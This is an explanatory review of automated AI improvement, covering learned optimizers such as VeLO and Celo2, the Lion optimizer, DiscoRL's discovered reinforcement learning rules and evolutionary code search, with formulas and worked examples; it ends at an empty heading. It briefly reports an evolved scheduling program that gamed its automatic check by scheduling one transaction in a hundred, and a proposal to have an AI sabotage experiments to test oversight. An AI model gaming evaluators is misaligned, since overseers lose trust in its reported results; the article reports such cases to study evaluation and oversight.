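# AI systems improving AI by methods human researchers do not use: the evidence

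## What counts as a method human researchers do not use

Automated AI improvement is the use of computer programs, often AI systems themselves, to improve the models, algorithms, software and data used to build AI. Some of these programs imitate a human researcher by reading papers, forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and writing a report. Others work very differently, by training one neural network to act as the training algorithm for another, testing thousands of model designs against an automatic score, or writing the text from which the next model learns. It is hard to judge how far such methods depart from human research, because the search method, its result and the idea behind the result can each be familiar or unfamiliar independently of the others.

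### How people train and improve a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. A language model, for instance, takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next word. The loss is a number that measures how wrong those predictions are on a batch of examples. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the parameters, and the formula at its core is the update rule. For AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give a rule that amounts to this:

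w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here w is a parameter, m is a running average of its recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The learning rate η sets the size of each step, λ pulls every parameter slightly toward zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. People devised this formula, and anyone with some calculus can read it.

The other ingredients are the architecture, the training data and the kernels. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained its 3-billion-parameter language model SmolLM3, lists the settings of a smaller model the team used for tests. Its architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections, has 16 layers, each with 32 attention heads, the components that relate a word to earlier words. Its training data is 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics.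 Its learning rate climbs to 0.0005 over the first 2,000 steps and then falls. Kernels are low-level programs that carry out single operations, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). A faster kernel shortens training and should leave the result the same.

People improve most of these ingredients by ablation. They start from a design that already works, change only one thing, train a small model and compare the results. A change that helps becomes part of the new baseline. For data, teams fix the architecture and vary the mixture. For kernels, engineers measure speed and check that the output has not changed. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred ablations for SmolLM3, and these, together with debugging, took 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. Trying everything would take too much compute, so people use their judgment to choose which experiments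 to run, and the SmolLM3 team advises against exhaustive searches over settings.

That judgment is often wrong. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text. Small experiments can also be misleading, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing at full scale. The team is confident, however, in discarding changes that hurt a small model.

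### Inner loop and outer loop

Choosing a learning rate is a small example of how a machine can take over this work. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low makes it slow. The inner loop trains a model at a given learning rate, and the outer loop changes the rate based on how well that training went. A researcher running the outer loop by hand looks at a plot of the loss, thinks about similar models and tries another value.

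In a grid search, researchers list values for each setting and try every combination instead of reasoning about which to use. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2019) built their baseline this way in *Learning an Adaptive Learning Rate Schedule*. They tried all 48 combinations of four starting learning rates, four intervals at which to lower the rate and three factors to lower it by, and kept the best.

They then trained a small neural network to adjust the learning rate. Every ten training steps, this controller receives a few measurements, including the current loss, the loss on examples kept out of training and the last learning rate, and outputs a factor by which to multiply the learning rate. After 1,000 steps, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which strengthens behavior that led to more reward, adjusts the controller's parameters, using the loss on the kept-out examples as the reward signal.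 Running the outer loop on a trainable network like this is called meta-training.

The controller raised one image classifier's test accuracy from 74.0% to 81.8%. In the other three comparisons, the gain was a percentage point or less. The controller kept an advantage of about half a point on a second set of images without further training. In two of the four cases, it raised the learning rate and then lowered it, which is the "warm up, then decay" pattern that people already used. The baseline schedules could only lower the rate, so adding a warm-up by hand might have closed some of the gap.

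An outer loop can also act on itself. In his 1987 diploma thesis, whose abstract Langdon reproduces in a bibliography of genetic programming, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a learning system treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. He conceded that the computers of the day were far too weak. Schmidhuber (2017) later described the work as genetic programming (evolving computer programs by variation and selection) applied recursively to itself. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, gave the idea its best-known modern form. Clune contrasted the "manual AI approach", in which people discover the building blocks of intelligence and then assemble them, with AI-generating algorithms, which would learn the architectures, the learning algorithms and the training environments.

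### Process, product and idea

The claim that people do not use a method can refer to the process, the product or the idea. The process differs when the search runs thousands of trials with no reason behind any single one, or follows gradients back through an entire training run, which no researcher does. The product differs when the result is not in a form that people write. For example, the controller of Xu and colleagues is in effect a learning-rate schedule, but it exists only as weights, and nobody can read the schedule off them. The idea differs when the content of the discovery is new to the field.

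The controller has an unusual process and an unusual product, but its idea is largely old. Lion, an optimizer found by an automated search over formulas, has only the unusual process. Its product is a short formula, and Wen and colleagues class it as a memory-saving variant of an existing method that uses only the sign of each gradient. Muon multiplies gradients by matrices, whereas AdamW scales them one number at a time. Its idea is fairly new, but people reached it by ordinary research and wrote it down as an ordinary algorithm. The novelty of an idea therefore doesn't show whether the method behind it was unusual.

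Unreadable products are also common in ordinary AI research. Every trained image classifier consists of weights that nobody wrote. Clune describes how computer vision researchers first programmed their systems by hand, then designed the visual features by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 learned the whole system from data. The unusual step is to also learn the parts that do the learning, instead of designing them by hand.

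| Route | Does the search resemble human work? | Is the product in a form people write? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | No: gradients or random variation across many training runs | No: network weights |
| Discovered reinforcement learning rule | No: the same, across many simulated agents | No in cases such as DiscoRL, a network that sets other agents' learning targets |
| Architecture search | No: automated trials over a menu of parts | Yes: a network design |
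| Evolutionary program search | Partly | Yes: source code |
| Kernel search | Partly | Yes: low-level code |
| Model-generated data | Partly: human-like writing and grading, at a volume people could not manage | Yes: text, tasks and grades |
| Human-like research agent | Yes, by design | Yes: code and a paper |

The table has no column for new ideas because none of the routes guarantees a new idea or rules one out. Someone has to compare each result with what researchers already knew.

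### The human-like research agent, and what lies between

The natural comparison for such methods is an AI agent that follows a researcher's routine of reading, hypothesizing, experimenting, analyzing and reporting. The standard example is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes it as a full pipeline of idea, experiment, paper and automated review, at about $15 per paper. Sakana AI also builds evolutionary search systems and presents the two as parts of one program, so the different methods don't come from rival camps.

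Surveys of the field mostly use criteria other than whether a system's work resembles a person's. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers by what a system improves and who validates the improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the target of the change and the source of the feedback. But their definition of the "improver" as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes is useful here, because a system can be human-like in one of these jobs and not in another.

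Evolutionary program search with language models is such a mixture, because it combines proposals that imitate people with selection by automatic score over a large population, which does not imitate people. Classic genetic programming edits code at random, and most of these edits break it. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced the random edits with a language model trained on records of programmers' changes to their own code. They planted up to five bugs in a short program and allowed each method a single edit to repair it. With all five bugs present, random editing did not succeed once in 100,000 attempts, while the language model succeeded some of the time. They saw this as the start of a bridge between evolution and search over human ideas. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program search system, is another such mixture.

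Human ideas also enter through the setup. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran Sakana's ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing circles into a square. It reached the earlier published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a bare prompt. People had also chosen how to formulate the problem and how to score the answers. It would be wrong to credit the search with these human contributions, or to credit a human-like agent with a hypothesis that was in its instructions.

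### Three questions, and the evidence that would answer them

One reason to separate these routes from human-like research is that their gains might grow differently with compute. A blind search can run a thousand times more trials without needing a thousand times more insight, though it may run out of things to find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts architecture search and automated tuning among the weak improvement loops already at work, and calls for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict from early data where such gains level off. Measuring this growth requires results at several compute budgets, counting the compute used by the search, because a single high score is little evidence of how gains grow.

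Oversight, meaning whether people can check a result before they rely on it, is a separate matter. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for whether oversight keeps pace with automated development. They suggest directing an AI system to sabotage experiments to see whether the company's safeguards catch it. A measure such as the rate at which reviewers detect planted faults would count as evidence of how well oversight works.

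Legibility is how well a person can understand what was found, why it works and when it will fail. Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm would likely produce a machine whose inner workings people do not understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that no existing automation metric measures whether staff understand the work. A good test would be whether people who have studied a discovery can predict its behavior in new cases. Oversight is possible without legibility, since engineers can check a kernel's output against a trusted version without knowing why the kernel is fast.

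These questions matter only if the gain is real, and many reported gains shrink under a fair comparison. The most basic requirement is that each method gets the same budget. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Their simple baseline had a language model write a batch of programs, then write more after seeing a random handful of those that ran, regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, although cost limited the researchers to one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The same standard applies to agents that imitate researchers. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) reports that, with compute fixed, classical search algorithms tuned a small language model better than language-model agents did, and that a hybrid of the two did best. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter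 Optimization?* (2026), a language model's apparent advantage came from the default settings it started with.

One run is rarely enough to compare search strategies, because the results depend partly on luck. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies forty times each on five tasks. On one task, the strategy that came last on a single run came first when the comparison used each strategy's best result from forty runs. The extra runs also produced a scheduling program that scored about four times higher than any earlier one through evaluator exploitation, or reward hacking. The program scheduled one transaction out of a hundred and skipped the rest, which the automatic check did not detect.

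Held-out tests, which are not used during the search, guard against some of this. Gideoni and colleagues tested automatically designed programs for coordinating language-model calls on competition mathematics. The designs that had scored best during the search did worse on the held-out test than a plain majority vote over repeated answers, because the search had picked candidates that scored well by chance on a noisy measure. But a held-out test with the same scoring flaw would not have caught the scheduler, so someone also has to read the winning program.

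An optimizer's speedup may also shrink on larger models. Researchers have claimed that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned ten alternatives and AdamW with equal care and found a speedup of at most 1.4 times, which fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Tuning AdamW's learning rate in one widely copied recipe was enough to double its speed, so some of the published gains came from comparison with a badly tuned baseline. Humans designed nearly all of these optimizers, but there is no reason to hold machine-found ones to a lower standard.

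Independent replication matters because even careful teams can reach opposite results. Two teams benchmarked optimizers at about the same time. Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below Mars, a refinement of AdamW, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon higher. Wen and colleagues suspect that most of the disagreement comes from how many examples each team processed per step.

A claim of self-improvement must also show that the mechanism that produces improvements has itself improved. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a successor system can score higher just because it has accumulated experience or started from a stronger base. The paper proposes giving the old and new improvers the same fresh problem and separately reporting the resources used for the upgrade.

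## Optimizers learned by training a neural network

A learned optimizer uses a small neural network in place of a hand-designed formula like AdamW's. The network turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters, and an outer loop adjusts the network's weights according to how well it trains a set of sample models. Nobody has to propose a better update rule or explain why one works. People still choose what information the network receives, which sample models are used and what happens to the network's output, and those choices account for much of the performance of the best current designs.

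### From gradient to update

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a recent and fairly simple learned optimizer. At every training step, the optimizer computes several features for each parameter of the model, including the gradient, the parameter's current value, a running average of squared gradients, and three running averages of past gradients (momentum) that decay at different rates. For a weight matrix, it also keeps averages of the squared gradients in each row and column, an idea from the hand-designed optimizer Adafactor.

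Celo2 then rescales each feature by its typical size across the layer and passes the features to a network with two hidden layers of eight units each. The network outputs one number, the proposed change to a single parameter. Celo2 applies the same network to each parameter separately, so it can train a model of any size. Finally, it rescales the proposed changes so their typical size is 1 and multiplies them by a learning rate.

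Leaving out weight decay, which works the same way in both, the two rules look like this:

Adam: w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Learned: w ← w − η · d / rms(d), where d = f(g, w, m₁, m₂, m₃, v, r, c)

Here g is the gradient, the m's are the momentum averages, v is the average of squared gradients, and r and c are the row and column averages. The network is f, its outputs are d, and rms(d) is the square root of the average of d² over the layer. Adam always uses m/√v, whereas f can combine its inputs in any way that a small network can represent. But f still builds on rules that people designed. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) lists 39 inputs for a closely related network, including Adam's m/√v.

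A toy example shows the arithmetic. Take a layer with two weights, 0.5 and −0.2. Their gradients are 0.3 and −0.1, and the running average m is 0.1 for both. The root mean square of the two gradients is 0.224, so the rescaled gradients are 1.34 and −0.45, while the rescaled averages are both 1. Suppose the network has only two hidden units and computes, from the rescaled values,

h₁ = max(0, m + g), h₂ = max(0, m − g), d = 0.02 · h₁ + 0.01 · h₂

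For the first weight, h₁ is 2.34 and h₂ is 0, so d is 0.047. For the second, h₁ is 0.55 and h₂ is 1.45, so d is 0.026. Dividing these two outputs by their root mean square, 0.038, gives 1.24 and 0.68. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first weight falls from 0.5 to 0.49876 and the second from −0.2 to −0.20068.

If v is 0.04 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second, Adam's m/√v is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, so Adam would move the second weight twice as far as the first. The toy network instead moves the first weight almost twice as far as the second. Multiplying all of the network's outputs by 100 would not change the step, because the last division would cancel the factor. The learning rate alone sets the overall size of the step, and the network determines only how the step is divided among the parameters.

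### Estimating the outer gradient

The outer loop needs the outer gradient, or meta-gradient, which measures how the loss of the practice models would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. The obvious way to compute it is backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, which here would work backward through an entire training run one operation at a time.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed why this fails in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), using an optimizer whose only trainable number is its learning rate θ. Each training step multiplies the effect of earlier steps by a factor that depends on θ and the curvature of the loss, and these factors compound over a long run. If the loss is w²/2 and w starts at 1, plain gradient descent reaches w = (1 − θ)ᵀ after T steps, and the derivative of the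 final loss with respect to θ is −T · (1 − θ)²ᵀ⁻¹. At θ = 2.1, slightly too high for stable training, this derivative is about 61 after 10 steps and about 17 billion after 100.

Long runs are also very sensitive to small changes. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam, at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs began alike and ended in very different places. The outer loss can therefore change almost discontinuously as the optimizer's weights change, and the gradient at a single point is then a poor guide to how to adjust them.

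Backpropagating through short windows of training keeps the gradient from exploding, but it favors immediate progress over the final result. When the same researchers tuned Adam's learning rate this way from a nearly ideal starting value, very short windows lowered the rate and made the final result worse.

Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation through the run. They add small random changes to the optimizer's weights, train models with the altered copies and compare the losses:

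outer gradient ≈ (1 / Nσ²) · Σ εᵢ · L(θ + εᵢ)

Here θ is the optimizer's weights, εᵢ is the random change in copy i, σ is the typical size of the changes, N is the number of copies, and L is the resulting loss. In practice, researchers use pairs of opposite changes. Suppose θ is a single number and σ is 0.01. If the copy with +0.01 reaches a loss of 2.30 and the copy with −0.01 reaches 2.34, the estimated gradient is −2, so the outer loop raises θ. The method in effect averages the outer loss over nearby values of θ, which smooths out the jumps.

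The drawback is cost, since every comparison takes complete training runs. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to update the optimizer after every short segment of a run without the short-window bias. Each copy of the inner training run keeps its own model from one segment to the next. At the start of a segment it draws a new random change εᵢ, trains for K steps with θ + εᵢ, and adds εᵢ to a running total ξᵢ. The estimate is then

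outer gradient ≈ (1 / Nσ²) · Σ ξᵢ · Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the loss during that segment. The total matters because the model's state at the start of a segment already reflects all the earlier changes. Using only the latest change would ignore those lasting effects. Some error remains because θ itself changes partway through the run, but small outer steps limit it. Celo2 uses this method with segments of 50 steps.

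### From 2016 to VeLO

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues trained an early learned optimizer for neural networks. The optimizer was an LSTM, a network with a memory, applied to each parameter separately. They trained it by backpropagating through windows of 20 steps. On a small digit classifier, it beat Adam and three other standard methods, each with a tuned learning rate. It still beat them when the classifier had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer, but it failed when the researchers replaced the classifier's sigmoid units with ReLU units, a very common type.

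The natural remedy was to train on more varied tasks. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained their optimizer on a huge range of image, language and other models, some of which were themselves learned optimizers. VeLO uses one LSTM per layer to generate the weights of a tiny network that updates the layer's parameters. Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), partly because VeLO used evolution strategies with complete training runs. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this was roughly ten times the compute of GPT-3.

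On a set of 83 tasks with small models, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and about half of them more than four times faster. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. VeLO needed no learning rate, only the planned number of training steps.

VeLO did much worse on tasks very different from those it was trained on. Metz and colleagues found that it fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters, a limit that Moudgil and colleagues put at 600 million. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and performed worse than untuned Adafactor. It also deteriorated in runs longer than about 200,000 steps and performed poorly on reinforcement learning.

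An independent test was less favorable even at moderate scale. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five standard optimizers on four tasks from an industry benchmark. They left the standard optimizers at their default settings, which should have helped VeLO, but it had the lowest training loss on only one task and was not faster overall. The planned number of steps also needed tuning. With that number set for 75% of the time limit, VeLO reached the target training loss for predicting ad clicks but missed it for classifying molecules. With it set for the full time limit, the results were reversed. The original evaluation was probably more favorable partly because its 83 tasks more closely resembled VeLO's practice tasks.

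### Celo2: a smaller network and less practice

Celo2 took the opposite approach to VeLO. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained it for only 4.5 GPU-hours on four tiny tasks, in which small networks classify digits, clothing, objects and house numbers in images of 8 by 8 pixels. They then used it to train language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than those networks. At that size, Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW, while VeLO failed. AdamW was a strong baseline because its settings came from earlier work with a larger tuning budget.

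Celo2 also worked on training runs longer than the ones it learned from, which lasted at most 2,000 steps. When used to train an image classifier for 50,000 steps, it beat AdamW and matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, it performed about as well as AdamW, while VeLO stalled.

To find out what made this possible, the researchers changed one choice at a time and trained a language model with 30 million parameters. They used Celo2-base, a simpler version in which the network updates every parameter.

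| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Standard: 8 hidden units per layer | 3.812 |
| 4 hidden units | 4.128 |
| 16 hidden units | 3.857 |
| 32 hidden units | 3.869 |
| No random rescaling of the practice models | 4.417 |
| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
| Normalization only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| A second output that sets the size of each change | 3.900 |

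Random rescaling had the largest effect. During meta-training, the researchers multiplied the practice models' starting parameters by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000, so that the network could not rely on parameters having a particular size. Normalization helped only when present from the start of meta-training. More hidden units or an extra output made the optimizer worse on the language model, which suggests a larger network fits its few practice tasks too closely. Most of these improvements limit what the network can learn, and the researchers found them by ordinary ablation.

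Celo2 needs more memory than Adam because it stores about five numbers per parameter, including the parameter itself, while Adam stores about three. The full version of Celo2 also takes about 1.3 times as long to run as Adam. Celo2-base takes no longer than Adam, because the small network accounts for very little of a training step.

### What people still design

The extra running time comes from orthogonalization, which Celo2 takes from the hand-designed optimizer Muon. The proposed changes to a weight matrix also form a matrix, usually dominated by a few directions. Orthogonalization makes all directions about equally strong, so that rare but useful ones have more effect. Both optimizers do this by applying a fixed matrix formula, the Newton–Schulz iteration, five times.

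The full version of Celo2 also uses AdamW to update the embeddings (the tables that turn words into numbers), biases and other one-dimensional parameters. People choose the learning rate, how it rises and falls during training, and the strength of weight decay. In the main tests, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each optimizer. VeLO had learned its own schedule of step sizes. Celo, the predecessor of Celo2, also had a learned schedule, and the researchers attribute Celo's failure on large models to it. On a language model the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the learned rule worked better with orthogonalization and AdamW than alone, even when the researchers added them only after meta-training.

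Comparing Celo2 with Muon on the same model shows how much the network itself contributes. Celo2's best variant scales its updates by 0.2, as the tested version of Muon does, so the only difference is that Celo2 orthogonalizes the network's output where Muon orthogonalizes the momentum. The two practically tied, with final validation losses of 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon. The default version of Celo2 finished behind Muon at 3.36785, although both versions of Celo2 were ahead of Muon for most of the run.

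A few GPU-hours of training on tiny images produced a substitute for momentum that transfers remarkably well to other tasks, where it matches momentum but does not yet outperform it.

### Two newer designs

Huang and colleagues kept Celo2's architecture but changed its meta-training. Every practice run normally starts with an untrained model, so the optimizer gets far more practice with early training than with late training. To correct this, their method, ELO, saves the model from the best point of a practice run and starts 80% of later runs from a saved model. On its own, this change made meta-training unstable, because the optimizer was trained on difficult late stages before it could handle early ones.

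ELO's outer loop therefore starts by rewarding the network only for matching the updates of a hand-designed optimizer, then gradually shifts the reward to reducing the practice models' loss. For Celo2, the best optimizer to imitate was Muon. Meta-training took about 6.4 GPU-hours on the same kind of tiny image tasks.

With ELO, Celo2 reached a lower loss than carefully tuned versions of AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, it did better than the original Celo2 but worse than Muon. On a standard image benchmark, a vision transformer trained with it reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for AdamW, and an older type of network reached 76.1%, compared with 75.8%, but these tests did not include Muon. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than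 strong hand-designed ones, and attribute this to the small practice tasks. One of them is also an author of Celo2, so their work isn't an independent test of that optimizer.

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restrict the network in a different way. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time: the latest gradient, then up to 2 earlier ones, then up to 4, and so on. For each group of at most 256 parameters, a network with 37,389 weights outputs one coefficient per stretch:

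w ← w − (α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + α₃S₃ + …)

Each S is a stored average and each α is a non-negative coefficient, so every update is a weighted sum of past gradients. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours and used backpropagation through windows of 20 steps. The bias from such short windows may be less harmful here because the output is tightly limited.

Choi and colleagues tested the optimizer on twelve small tasks, nine of which involved classifying nodes in graphs. On average, it did 5.3% better than Adam with default settings. Adam tuned for each task did 2.9% better than the default, and tuned gradient descent with momentum, a much older method, did 3.7% better. None of these hand-designed optimizers followed the standard practice of lowering the learning rate during training, so they were weaker than they could have been.

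In the same test, VeLO did 4.5% better than default Adam, and Celo2 did 6.0% worse. Choi and colleagues used Celo2's recommended settings and did not tune its learning rate for each task. This is a fair test of performance without tuning, but Celo2's designers deliberately left that tuning to the user.

The largest model in their study was BERT-Base, a language model with 109.5 million parameters. They again used Adam for the embeddings and output layer, and the loss was 7.410, the same as with Adam alone. But a model with only 4.4 million parameters reached losses of about 3.5 on the same text collection. Neither optimizer appears to have trained the larger model properly, so the tie is poor evidence that the method scales.

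### Lion: a search that produced a formula

A Google team found Lion in 2023 by evolving short programs and simplifying the best one. The whole rule, without weight decay, fits on two lines:

w ← w − η · sign(0.9 · m + 0.1 · g)

m ← 0.99 · m + 0.01 · g

Lion mixes the running average of past gradients with the current gradient, keeps only the sign, and moves every parameter by the same amount. In the toy example above, the mix is 0.12 for the first weight and 0.08 for the second, both positive, so both weights fall by the full learning rate. The formula shows that the size of a gradient affects only how it mixes with earlier gradients. Celo2's rule, by contrast, is a few hundred numbers, and working out what it does takes experiments. One experimental study of learned optimizers, *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023), found that they differed clearly from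 Adam but had similarities with Lion.

Lion saves memory by keeping one running average per parameter, while Adam keeps two and Celo2 keeps four plus row and column averages. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, Lion was not among the fastest optimizers. Those all multiplied gradients by matrices, as Muon does, while Lion handles each parameter separately.

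## Reinforcement learning rules discovered from experience

A reinforcement learning rule sets the targets that an agent's predictions and policy (the probabilities with which it chooses actions) move toward. In Q-learning, for example, the agent predicts the total future reward of each action. The target for a prediction is the reward just received plus the highest prediction for the next state, which is slightly discounted because that reward comes later.

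With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 and a best next prediction of 5, the target is 5.5, so a prediction of 5 moves up a little. Building a target partly from the agent's own later predictions is called bootstrapping. An optimizer such as Adam then changes the parameters to move the prediction toward the target. The learned optimizers above automate this last step, while discovering a new rule automates how the targets are set.

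### LPG: learning what to predict

Researchers had tried for years to learn parts of such rules, but usually kept the value function, the prediction of future reward that Q-learning and most other methods depend on. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) also left the choice of what to predict to the outer loop. Its agent outputs a policy and a vector of 30 numbers, y, with no assigned meaning. The rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is an LSTM that processes a short stretch of the agent's experience in reverse order. At each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It outputs an adjustment to that action's probability and a target for y. Because it never receives the screen or the list of actions, the same rule can train agents in very different games.

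This is hard to learn, because y has no effect on behavior until the LSTM learns to use it. The researchers had to stabilize meta-training by hand, adding four terms to the objective and a procedure that picked a suitable learning rate for each environment. LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed method, on most of its training environments, while a version that used an ordinary value function in place of y did much worse.

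Those environments were toy problems, such as small grid worlds and short chains of decisions with delayed rewards. Agents trained with LPG still learned to play a number of Atari games at a respectable level.

### How DiscoRL works

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., *Nature*, 2025) scaled the idea up. In its system, DiscoRL, a meta-network produces the targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its initial learning rule is random.

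The agent has five outputs, whose sizes appear in *disco-torch*, a community version of the code. Two have no preset meaning: y, with 600 numbers for the current observation, and z, with 600 numbers for each possible action. The other three are the policy π, the action values q, which predict future reward as in Q-learning, and a prediction of the agent's own policy one step later. A detailed summary of the article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives the agent's loss in simplified form:

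L(θ) = E[ D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux ]

Here θ stands for the agent's parameters, and π̂, ŷ and ẑ are the meta-network's targets for the policy and the two free vectors. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. L_aux is the loss for the action values and the policy prediction, and E is an average over the agent's experience. If the policy gives "left" and "right" 50% each and the target is 60% and 40%, D is about 0.02, and an update makes "left" a little more likely.

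The outer loop improves the meta-network with a meta-gradient:

∇_η J(η) ≈ E[ ∇_η θ · ∇_θ J(θ) ]

η is the meta-network's parameters and J is the total reward the agent can expect. The second factor, ∇_θ J(θ), is how much that reward would change with each of the agent's parameters. The first, ∇_η θ, is how much the agent's parameters, after several updates, would differ if the meta-network had been slightly different. E is now an average over many agents in many environments. Suppose η and θ are single numbers. If raising η by 1 would have raised θ by 0.1, and raising θ by 1 would add 3 points of reward, the meta-gradient is 0.3, and the outer loop increases η.

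Computing ∇_η θ means backpropagating through the agent's own updates, and the resources this takes grow in proportion to the number of updates, as Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. DiscoRL therefore backpropagates through only a window of updates, as LPG did, which favors quick gains, as it does with learned optimizers. Kemaev and colleagues, several of whom worked on DiscoRL, cut memory use by up to 95% and running time by up to 25% by computing the derivatives in a different order. They leave open whether the approach can work for networks with billions of parameters. Such rules can also be learned without meta-gradients, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the options in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

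The finished meta-network is small: Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, counts 754,778 parameters in the released version. Its main part is an LSTM that processes experience in reverse, as LPG does. A second LSTM keeps a memory throughout the agent's training and adjusts the first.

### Results on games

The team discovered one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games. It discovered a second, Disco103, from those games plus the 16 games of ProcGen, which have randomly generated levels, and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. In every test, the team kept the rule fixed and used it to train new agents from scratch.

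Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any published hand-designed rule. The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. But Disco57 was discovered using these same games, so benchmarks not used in its discovery are better evidence of a general improvement.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
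| Atari | Used in discovery: 13.86 | Used in discovery: about the same |
| ProcGen | Held out: ahead of the published methods compared | Used in discovery: better than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | Held out: competitive | Held out: human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Held out: third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition | Held out: better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Held out: behind Disco103 | Held out: close to MuZero, a strong planning system |

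The NetHack result is impressive because the agent had no hand-made subtasks or extra rewards for that game. But all of these benchmarks are games or game-like, and most have a short list of possible actions. They provide little evidence about robotics, where actions are usually continuous.

According to Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, the rules improve with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. Comparing Disco57 with Disco103 can't separate these causes, because Disco103 had more varied environments but also 206 agents instead of 128 and almost twice the compute. LPG's weaker performance on Atari also doesn't show how much the toy environments held it back, since DiscoRL also has a larger meta-network and more kinds of prediction.

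Other evidence indicates that the choice of environments matters. According to the summary in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jackson and colleagues made learned rules generalize better by having a program select the training environments adversarially.

### Is this cheaper than human research?

Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to about three of the longest training runs for a single agent, at 200 million steps each. The DiscoRL team presents this as efficient compared with manual design, in which people try one version of a rule after another.

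Three runs per game still adds up to about 34 billion steps across the 57 games. Each step also took more compute than in an ordinary experiment, because the outer loop had to compute meta-gradients. Disco57 used 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 64 hours, and Disco103 used 2,048 for 60 hours, or 122,880 core-hours. That is a small fraction of the compute used for VeLO, but far more than most academic groups can afford.

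The figure also covers only a single discovery run, not the experiments needed to get the discovery process working or the five years of research between LPG and DiscoRL. A fair count for a hand-designed rule would also include its abandoned predecessors, which researchers rarely track. The efficiency claim is more convincing for the next rule than for the first, because the method now exists and a team with the hardware can use it to produce a new rule from a new set of environments in a few days.

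### What people still supplied

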